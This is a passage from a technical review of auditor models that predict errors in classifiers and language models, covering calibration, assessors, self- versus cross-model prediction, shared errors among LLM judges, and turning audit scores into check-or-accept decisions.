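
Both auditors improved on the base model's own confidence only when the labels were noisy, and the white-box auditor was then clearly better. With clean labels, there was no improvement even on unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues similarly found that internal activity in language models added most when the other evidence was weak.

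The white-box auditor did well under noise even though many of the error labels it learned from were wrong. If the base model was about as accurate on the auditor's training images as on the test images, roughly half of the recorded errors were false, meaning the output was right and the reference label was wrong. But the noise was random, so these false errors contained no pattern for the auditor to learn.

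Shen, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, also use several internal layers, but their auditor predicts the category instead of the error label. They object that earlier right/wrong auditors rely on a single estimate of their parameters, which can be unreliable when there are few validation cases. Their auditor gives each category $k$ a positive number $\alpha_k$. These numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes how plausible different sets of category probabilities are. The estimated probability of category $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these numbers.

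With three categories, the values (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each category a probability of one third. The small sum indicates that there is little evidence about the case, as one would expect for an unfamiliar image. The large sum indicates good evidence that the case is ambiguous. A single confidence score cannot separate these situations. In training, the auditor maximises the following quantity, averaged over the cases:

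$$\psi(\alpha_y) - \psi(\alpha_0) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the true category and $\psi$ is the digamma function. The first two terms are the expected log-probability of the true category. The last term penalises the auditor for moving away from a distribution that treats all sets of probabilities as equally plausible, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

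This auditor trains on the same cases as the base model, so it needs no additional training data, but it could inherit the base model's overconfidence. Shen and colleagues found that the usual rule of stopping training at the lowest validation loss worked poorly. They instead stop when the auditor performs best on its intended task. To detect unfamiliar images, for example, they add noise to copies of the validation images and stop when the auditor best separates the noisy copies from the originals.

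### When almost every output is right

A base model that is right 98% of the time makes only 200 errors on 10,000 labelled cases. An auditor trained on these cases may never give an output an error probability above 0.5, in which case it flags nothing at that threshold. Lowering the threshold solves this, but the auditor still has only 200 errors to learn from. They may not cover all the ways the base model fails, and a flexible auditor can memorise them.

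Rare errors also make an auditor hard to test. A test set of 1,000 outputs would contain about 20 errors. If the auditor catches 10 of them, its recall is 50%, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

Training on the base model's own training cases makes the shortage worse, and all three reviewers of the ConfidNet paper questioned this choice. Developers often train a neural network until it gets every training case right. The top probability and the probability of the true category are then equal on all of those cases, so ConfidNet can only learn to copy the base model's confidence. The reviewers suggested training it on held-out data, but this leaves fewer cases for training the base model. Chen and colleagues' classifier reached 90.4% accuracy with 30,000 training images, compared with a reported 92.5% for the same design with all 50,000. Out-of-fold predictions avoid this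 loss of training data but require training the base model several times.

One reviewer also suggested making the loss more sensitive to errors. If each error counts $w$ times as much as a right output, an auditor that should estimate an error probability of $p$ will instead learn to give

$$g = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

If 2% of outputs are wrong, weighting each error by 49 gives errors and right outputs equal total influence in training. An output with a true error probability of 0.02 then scores 0.5, and one with a probability of 0.10 scores 0.84. The outputs keep their order, but the scores are no longer calibrated. The developer can recover the probability with $p = g/(g + w(1-g))$, where $g$ is the score and $w$ is the weight. Weighting may help training focus on the errors, but it adds no new ones, and giving 200 errors so much influence makes the auditor more likely to memorise them.

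A target more detailed than an error label makes better use of the correct outputs. A correct output that the base model gave a probability of 0.55 was closer to being wrong than one it gave 0.99. ConfidNet's target preserves this difference, which the error label loses. The advantage shrinks if the base model gives nearly all its outputs probabilities close to 1.

There is little evidence on how well these models work when the base model is 98% accurate. Totakura and Chakraborty deliberately trained weak base models, so errors were plentiful. Chen and colleagues' clean-label auditor had roughly 1,000 errors to learn from but did no better than the base model's confidence. Qiu and Miikkulainen report average precision for errors, which drops sharply when false alarms outnumber real errors. RED also ranked first on that measure, with an average rank of 1.39 against 2.93 for the top probability,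 but these averages combine 125 datasets and do not isolate those with few errors.

### Predicting success before the base model runs

In 2022, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed proposed *assessors*, auditors that predict whether a system will succeed before it produces an output. One assessor can cover many systems if it receives a description of each. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of an assessor that could predict how safe a particular journey in a self-driving car would be before the car sets off.

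Predicting failures in advance can also save computation. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes earlier work in which a small model predicted the failures of much larger language models, which made it possible to reject almost half of those failures without running the larger models. But an assessor of this kind gives the same score to every answer a system might produce to a question, right or wrong.

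Training an assessor for one language model requires that model's results on many questions, and developers replace their models often. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore trained a *generic* assessor on the results of several older models. They represented each model by its successes and failures on a fixed set of about 100 reference questions. To predict whether a new model will answer a question correctly, a user runs the model on the reference questions, then gives the assessor those results and a numerical representation of the new question.

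They tested this on two collections of benchmarks. In the larger one, with 37,529 reasoning questions, the generic assessor trained on older OpenAI models and then predicted which questions four versions of GPT-4 would answer correctly. A specific assessor, built for a single version, needed that version's results on 26,270 questions. On the kinds of questions used in training, the specific assessor was always better than the generic one, but usually by a small margin. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate selection methods.

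The results were considerably worse on new kinds of task. For example, accuracy generally fell when the researchers trained assessors without arithmetic questions and tested them on arithmetic, or did the same with causal reasoning. Even the specific assessor did poorly in some of these tests, so the small number of reference questions was not the main problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that their representation of the questions may have missed what makes a question hard, or that the successes of language models may be inherently difficult to predict outside familiar tasks.

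The assessor in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* supports the first explanation. Its random forest receives 19 ratings of each question instead of its text. Eighteen measure what the question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, on a scale from 0 to "5+". The nineteenth measures how hard the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics, so the method also works on questions without reference labels.

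The study covered 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. It compared predictions based on the demand ratings with those of a random forest given averaged word vectors and those of a language model fine-tuned on the question text. The researchers tested all three on familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks held out of training. Each cell gives AUROC and then ECE, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones.

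| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand ratings only matched the fine-tuned model's AUROC, but they were much better calibrated. Training on the ratings took 4 seconds per language model on a laptop processor, not counting the time to rate the questions, whereas fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks, predictions from the ratings were clearly better, while those from the word vectors fell below chance. Much of the failure on unfamiliar questions therefore seems to come from the assessor's inputs.

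Even with the ratings, predictions were less accurate on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, especially for models trained to reason at length before answering. AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for the reasoning model o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. The paper attributes this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the strongest models often succeeded even at the highest demand levels. The o1 model answered 84% of the questions correctly. Newer, more capable models would probably make even fewer errors on the same questions, so an assessor for them would need to be trained on harder ones.

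## When a second model can see errors the first cannot

An obvious objection to second-model auditing is that an auditor's success would only show that the base model was badly built. If the available evidence shows that an output is probably wrong, a good base model should have used that evidence to give a better one.

The objection is partly right, and *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) works out how far.

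### The loss a model should expect

Take a base model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability $p$ of yes. Once the true answer $y$ is known (1 for yes, 0 for no), its squared loss is $(y-p)^2$. The probability also implies how large a loss to expect. If the answer really were yes with probability $p$, the average loss would be

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This is the model's *self-estimate* of its loss, and it costs nothing, since it needs neither an auditor nor labels. If the true rate of yes answers is $p^*$ instead, the average loss is

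$$p^*(1-p)^2 + (1-p^*)p^2 = p(1-p) + (p^*-p)(1-2p).$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in a group of cases where only 60% of the answers are yes. Its self-estimated loss is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The real average loss is $0.09 + (-0.3)(-0.8) = 0.33$, more than three times as much.

Gollakota and colleagues define an auditor's *advantage* as the mean squared error of the model's self-estimate of its loss minus that of the auditor's estimate. In this group, the model's loss is 0.01 for each yes and 0.81 for each no. The model's self-estimate is 0.09 every time, which has a mean squared error of 0.2112. An auditor that predicts 0.33 every time has a mean squared error of 0.1536, so its advantage is 0.0576.

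The objection conflates predicting errors with avoiding them. Yes is still the best answer for every case in this group. Only the base model's confidence was wrong, so it could not have avoided these errors by answering differently. An auditor that puts the chance of an error at 40% instead of 10% still helps someone decide which answers to check.

### Why an advantage reveals a flaw

A model can make this kind of mistake and still be calibrated overall. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 cases a 0.9 probability of being yes, and 900 of them are. The model is perfectly calibrated on these cases, even if they consist of a group of 250 in which 60% are yes and a group of 750 in which all are.

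*Multicalibration* is the stricter requirement that probabilities match frequencies within every group in some chosen collection, as well as on average. Formally, each group corresponds to a function $c$ that gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest value of

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p(x))\,c(x)]\,\big|$$

over all the functions in the collection. With a weight of 1 for the group of 250 and 0 for everyone else, this comes to $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$.

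The paper's main theorem ties the two ideas together. An auditor with an advantage of $\alpha$ always reveals a multicalibration failure of at least $\alpha/2$, and a failure of size $\beta$, of the kind that affects the loss, can always be turned into an auditor with an advantage of at least $\beta^2$. The reason is a short identity:

$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (y-p)(1-2p).$$

The left side is the difference between the actual loss and the self-estimate. An auditor can therefore improve on the self-estimate only by predicting $y-p$, the gap between the truth and the model's probability. Anyone who can predict that gap can also correct the probability. In the example, changing 0.9 to 0.6 for the first group and to 1.0 for the second lowers the average loss from 0.09 to 0.06.

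The objection is right that such an advantage exposes a flaw in the base model, but the people who need the audit often can't fix the model because another company trained it. Developers who can retrain it could improve its multicalibration instead. Gollakota and colleagues show that if a model's multicalibration is good enough, its self-estimates nearly match those of the best auditor in a given class, for a large family of loss functions at once. They regard this as the ideal outcome of training, and an auditor's remaining advantage as a sign that training isn't finished.

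Their experiments fit the theory. They trained six types of base model to predict credit defaults and the results of a bank's marketing calls, then measured calibration in 13 and 15 subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education. They also trained four types of auditor on the squared loss. The worse a base model's calibration in its worst subgroup, the larger the auditor's advantage. The advantage was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated. Auditing a well-trained classifier may therefore achieve little if the auditor uses only the inputs that the classifier already had.

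The theory implies that an auditor of squared loss has a blind spot at $p = 0.5$, where the factor $1-2p$ is zero. A model that gives 0.5 to every case has a loss of 0.25 whatever the answers are, so its self-estimate is exactly right even if every answer is yes and the model is useless. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing with several loss functions whose blind spots lie in different places. Having the auditor predict error labels instead of squared loss also avoids the problem. If the model outputs yes whenever $p$ is at least 0.5 and all the answers are yes, its confidence implies that half its outputs are wrong, but the labels show no errors, and an auditor can learn that difference.

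### Three levels of access

How much an auditor can add depends on what it receives, and the paper distinguishes three levels:

- A *prediction-only* auditor receives the base model's probability.
- An *input-aware* auditor also receives the input.
- A *representation-aware* auditor receives some further description of the case as well. This can be internal, such as the base model's hidden states, or external, such as another model's hidden states or an expert's notes.

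A prediction-only auditor has no advantage over a calibrated model. Across the 1,000 cases above, the average loss is 0.09, as the self-estimate implies, and the auditor can't tell from the probability of 0.9 which group a case belongs to. An input-aware auditor can learn to tell the groups apart.

A powerful enough auditor could work out anything in the base model's internal representations from the input, if necessary by running the base model itself. Access to these representations therefore mostly helps auditors that are smaller than the base model or have little else to go on, as in the study of hidden states in a stack. It also follows that if a network has one output for its prediction and another for its expected loss, the loss output should not be much better than the self-estimate. If it is, the prediction output has failed to use information that the network had already computed.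 This argument applies to classifiers. Segment Anything, a widely used model for outlining objects in images, also has an output that predicts how well each outline fits, but its base prediction may not come with a self-estimate.

The objection fails completely when external representations contain information that is missing from the input. Gollakota and colleagues describe a network trained on X-rays from several hospitals. A hospital that uses it may also have a doctor's observations and the patient's history. An auditor that receives these can predict errors that no base model could have avoided from the X-ray alone. The shop's auditor would have the same advantage if it received each customer's order history, which the base model never had.

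### Does a model judge its own answers best?

The base model itself might seem the most natural source of extra information about a language model's errors. It may have *privileged knowledge*, which is information about its own correctness that an outside model cannot recover. If it has much of this knowledge, the best auditor would be a copy of the model or a probe of its internal activity.

Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to judge their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions. Each auditor trained on roughly 10,000 graded cases. One version gave the auditor the question and the answer, while the other gave it only the question and had it predict whether the base model would get it right. The table gives the AUROC.

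| Base model | Auditor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen (itself) | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama (itself) | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |

With the answers included, Qwen was the better auditor of both models, by a wide margin for Llama's answers. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's broader knowledge, as it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. An auditor that can work out the right answer can compare it with the one it is auditing. Without the answers, this knowledge matters less, and the two auditors performed similarly.

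Results were similar without any training. Five smaller models each judged their own answers and those of the other four. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. Mistral-7B was the worst judge of its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.844 for Qwen3-8B. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their correctness.

Averaging over both directions cancels out the stronger auditor's general lead. When the auditor sees only the question, self-prediction then comes out ahead of cross-prediction in the table above, at 0.755 against 0.743, and slightly ahead in two pairs of smaller models that the paper also reports. When the auditor also sees the answer, cross-prediction leads, at 0.830 against 0.813. These differences are small, but a plausible reason for the reversal is that whatever led a model to a wrong answer is likely to make the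 same answer look right when the model judges it.

### Learning from the records of many models

If the auditor doesn't have to be the base model, it can also learn from other models' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B auditor on the graded answers of eight models from several families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each training case included the name of the model that produced the answer. For comparison, they trained eight separate auditors, each on the graded answers of a single model.

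The general auditor did better than the specific auditors for all eight base models. On MMLU, its average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the specific auditors, and it classified 82.9% of answers correctly as right or wrong, compared with 80.7%. Both kinds were well calibrated, with an average ECE below 0.03. Even on Qwen3-8B's answers, the general auditor had an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. The general auditor had eight times as many training cases as each specific one, so its advantage could come from more varied data, more data, or both. Either way, a developer with a short record of a model's errors can supplement it with other models' records.

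The general auditor also worked on new base models. It had no training cases from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, but its AUROC on Phi-3-mini was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for an auditor trained on that model's record. On Qwen3-32B, the general and model-specific auditors were practically equal, at 0.877 and 0.876. A developer who replaces the base model may therefore not have to train a new auditor from scratch.

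The researchers varied the auditor's input to find out what it was using. Adding the chosen option to the question raised the general auditor's accuracy by 7 percentage points but the specific auditor's by only 4, which suggests that training on many models taught the general auditor to compare answers with its own knowledge. Adding the full wording of the response helped further, since phrasing can signal doubt. Removing the model's name had less effect, lowering the auditor's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 when the only other inputs were the question and the chosen option.

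New kinds of question gave the auditor more trouble than new models did. The researchers tested the MMLU-trained auditor on TriviaQA, a collection of open-ended trivia questions.

| Auditor on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model asked whether the answer is right | 0.827 | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Trained on TriviaQA records | 0.844 | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Trained on MMLU records | 0.828 | 0.105 | 0.896 |
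| Trained on MMLU records, then recalibrated | 0.844 | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The transferred auditor ranked answers as well as the one trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were badly off. Recalibrating them with a curve fitted to 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers, removed nearly all of the difference. A curve that only rises cannot improve the ranking, so this repair works only if the auditor still ranks answers well on the new data. It did here, but both collections test general knowledge, and a larger change of subject could damage the ranking too.

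An untrained auditor can also use the record if it is given the five most similar past cases along with each new one. When Qwen3-32B audited answers by Gemma3-27B, adding these cases raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796, while the trained general auditor reached 0.865 on the same answers. Adding them didn't help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these can hide privileged knowledge because two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In the paper's data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside model's internal activity may therefore predict the base model's success simply because it reflects the outside model's own chance of success.

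The study used linear probes trained on hidden states recorded at the end of the question, before the model answered. A self-probe used the base model's own hidden states, and an external probe used those of another model. Both predicted whether the base model would answer correctly. The main experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

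On the full test sets, the self-probes had no reliable advantage, consistent with Xiao and colleagues' results. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the self-probes did better for all three models on all three factual sets, and all nine differences were statistically significant. In mathematics, external probes did as well or better.

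On factual questions, the difference was close to zero in the early layers, appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues think this suggests the private information concerns memory, because whether a model can retrieve a particular fact depends on its training. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself, which any model can read.

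The advantage is real but small. The paper reports about 5%, which appears to mean that the self-probe closed about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. The differences in AUROC are smaller. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the statistically significant differences ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. Together, these figures imply that the self-probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions. Both the self-probes and the outside model were therefore close to guessing, so the small advantage has little value.

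The test also puts external probes at a disadvantage. Whenever the outside model is right on one of these questions, the base model is wrong, so any sign that the outside model is right misleads the probe about the base model. On ordinary questions, the same sign helps. The disagreement test is good for detecting private information, but it probably exaggerates how much an outside auditor would lose by not having it. A developer also can't limit the audit to these questions, because finding them requires the reference labels.

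### Explanations and predicted changes

Two other papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions on the related question of whether a model has privileged knowledge of *why* it gives the answers it does.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a case that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. The score was the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed. If predictions are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one, the explanation has removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 20%.

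The models' own explanations scored between 11% and 37%. The researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had made the same decision. The score fell in all five families tested, from a drop of 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, even when the outside model was the stronger one. Access to their own hidden reasoning might have helped some models, but the Gemma models don't produce any and still scored higher with their own explanations.

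Explanations that are better on average can still mislead in particular cases. Depending on the model that wrote them, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a traffic dilemma by a principle of not intervening, but intervened when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage. They collected odd behaviour from ordinary use of language models and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a model misread a short program's behaviour in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the program's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They built a large set of yes-or-no questions from many such experiments, each asking whether a given edit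 would change a model's behaviour.

They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer these questions about themselves and about each other, with 23,944 examples each time. For both base models, the outside model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model itself did. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether an answer would change if a planted hint were removed. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that on a broader task both models need more data to learn the general patterns before any private information can make a difference.

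The training may also explain the conflict with the results of Mayne and colleagues. Their outside models had no record of how the first model usually decides, and explained their own decisions, which matched the first model's in that case. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the outside model had learned from thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour. If that is the reason, a long record can make up for the lack of inside access, and a trained auditor has such a record. Neither study tested how well insiders and outsiders predict whether an answer is correct, so both are only indirect evidence about error detection.

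Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity would help an outside model predict the effects of edits. Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 with only the transcript and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three tools. One tool lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654. The tools' outputs often included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The usefulness of internal access therefore depends on the method for reading it.

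For an ordinary audit of correctness, these studies suggest that a knowledgeable outside model with a long record works better than a copy of the base model. Probing the base model's internal activity may help a little on factual questions.

### Errors that the auditor shares

An outside auditor is only useful on a given error if it doesn't make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Suppose a base model makes 1,000 errors on four-option questions, and an auditor that relies on its own answers would also get 700 of those questions wrong. If the two chose their wrong options independently, the auditor would agree with about 233 of the errors. At the 60% rate, it would agree with 420.

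Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Every pair was above the random rate. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher between models from the same company and 7.6 points higher between models with the same underlying architecture. But using a different supplier doesn't guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

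Shared errors can also come from a wrong answer key, which marks good models wrong when they agree on the correct answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, from a set of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same answer. A count like this can't show whether the models share a misconception or the key is wrong.

Any comparison of errors has to allow for accuracy, because two models that are nearly always right will agree most of the time whatever their mistakes look like. An older measure, *error consistency*, does this with

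$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect if their errors were independent. For two models with 90% accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap.

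Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that this measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the formula but changes both quantities. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. If all questions have $n$ options, expected agreement becomes

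$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option.

Suppose two fully confident models are wrong on the same 10% of four-option questions. Their error consistency is 1 whichever wrong options they choose. Their CAPA is 1 if they always choose the same wrong option, but only 0.46 if they never do. The difference matters in an audit because an auditor that would choose a different wrong answer can still flag the base model's answer as wrong.

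Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study judges that mark answers without a reference. Nine judges marked the free-form answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Models more similar to a judge received higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers by its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

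Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found the same with their own measure, even after accounting for company and architecture. The models in both studies are now old, but the problem showed no sign of having gone away in the 2026 test on Colombian law, where models that missed a question nearly always chose the same wrong option.

An auditor that is less capable than the base model can also raise false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models that are more accurate than themselves, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as wrong.

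An auditor trained on reference labels can catch some errors that an untrained judge would miss. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that no *unsupervised* way of combining models' answers recovers the knowledge scattered among them. An auditor trained on error labels is supervised, and it can learn that answers about filing deadlines, for example, are often wrong even if it would give the same wrong deadlines itself. It can't learn to flag an isolated false fact that resembles nothing in its training data. To catch such an error, the auditor needs evidence that neither model had, such as the text of the statute.

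## Turning audit scores into decisions and error-rate estimates

Even an auditor with good evidence only gives each output a score. Someone has to use the scores to decide which outputs to check, and managers often also want to estimate the total number of errors. Both the decision and the estimate depend on the base error rate as well as on the auditor.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose the shop's base model sorts 10,000 messages and gets 5% of them wrong. At its current threshold, the auditor flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs.

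| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Correct outputs | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only 30% of the flags are right, because false alarms come from the correct outputs, which far outnumber the wrong ones. The audit still helps, because a clerk who reads the flagged messages finds an error in almost one in three, compared with one in twenty across all messages. Only 1.2% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

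Now suppose the base model improves and errs on only 1% of messages, while the auditor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. The auditor flags 80 of the 100 errors and 990 of the 9,900 correct outputs, so its flags are right about 7% of the time. The relation is simplest in odds:

$$\text{odds of an error after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

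Recall divided by the false-alarm rate is 8 here. Multiplying the odds that an output is wrong by 8 gives the odds that a flag is right. At a 5% base error rate, the odds rise from 5 to 95 to 40 to 95, so about 30% of flags are right. At a 1% base error rate, they rise from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99, so about 7% are right. For half the flags to be right at a 1% base error rate, the fraction would have to be 99, which at 80% recall requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

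### Setting the threshold from costs

Flags that are right 7% of the time may or may not be worth reading, depending on the costs. Let a check cost $r$ and a missed error cost $m$, and assume for now that a check always puts an error right. Accepting an output with error probability $g$ costs $gm$ on average, so a check is cheaper when

$$g > \frac{r}{m}.$$

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which deals with classifiers that can decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form, in which the classifier abstains whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining.

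If a check costs £2 and a misfiled message costs £50, the threshold for checking an output is a 4% chance of error. The table divides the 10,000 outputs into four bands by score, assuming the scores are calibrated.

| Band | Outputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| High | 950 | 160 | 17% |
| Low | 2,650 | 70 | 2.6% |
| Lowest | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |

The shop should check the 1,350 flagged outputs in the top two bands. The checks cost £2,700 and the 100 missed errors cost £5,000, a total of £7,700. Checking nothing would cost £25,000 and checking everything £20,000. If a missed error cost £100, the threshold would fall to 2% and the third band would also be worth checking. If it cost £10, the threshold would rise to 20% and only the first band would be worth checking.

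The rule doesn't need exact probabilities, because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, only the side of the threshold matters. The shop would treat an output the same way whether its score was 17% or 60%. Calibration errors do harm when they put scores on the wrong side of the threshold, which can happen when the base error rate changes. At a base error rate of 1%, the average flag is still worth checking, since its 7% chance of being a real error is above the 4% threshold. But the error rate in the "high" band falls from 17% to 3.7%, which is too low to justify a check. An auditor trained at the old rate would still score those outputs at about 17%.

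### The gap to a perfect ranking

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when a score passes a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise abstains. With an auditor, the system accepts $f(x)$ if $g \leq \tau$ and otherwise sends the case to a person. Moving $\tau$ changes both the coverage and the accuracy on the accepted outputs, and the *accuracy–coverage curve* plots one against the other. A perfect ranking reaches the accuracy limit from the MetaErr comparison, which is $a/c$ capped at 100%, where $a$ is the base accuracy and $c$ is the coverage.

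| Bands accepted | Coverage | Accuracy | Perfect ranking | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest only | 60% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Lowest and low | 86.5% | 98.8% | 100% | 1.2 |
| All but the highest | 96% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 1.7 |
| All | 100% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an upper bound on this gap with five terms:

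$$\Delta(c) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is noise. Some accepted cases are ambiguous, and even the best possible classifier would get a share of them wrong.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ reflects the base model's limits, meaning how much worse it does on the accepted cases than the best possible classifier.
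- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It compares the accepted outputs with the same number of outputs that have the highest true chance of being correct.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is sampling error. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many labels.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

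The terms don't add up to the gap. Every accepted error comes from noise or the base model's limits, so the ranking term counts some of the same errors again. The paper's formula for the second term also seems faulty. For a two-category classifier, it gives zero whenever the output is category 1, even if category 0 is more likely.

A simpler way to split the gap is exact and suits an auditor, whose base model is fixed. Suppose the best possible use of the auditor's inputs would leave 60 errors among the 8,650 accepted outputs instead of 100. Poor ranking then accounts for 0.5 points of the 1.2-point gap. The other 0.7 points would remain under any ranking based on the same inputs, so reducing them would require new evidence or a better base model.

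Recalibration like that of the TriviaQA auditor keeps the outputs in the same order, so it can't change the accuracy–coverage curve. If the shop divided every score by five, the "high" band would score about 3.4% and fall below the 4% threshold of Chow's rule, but at any coverage the shop would accept the same outputs as before. Grouping scores into a few wide bins can lower the curve, because outputs in the same bin become tied and the system has to choose among them at random.

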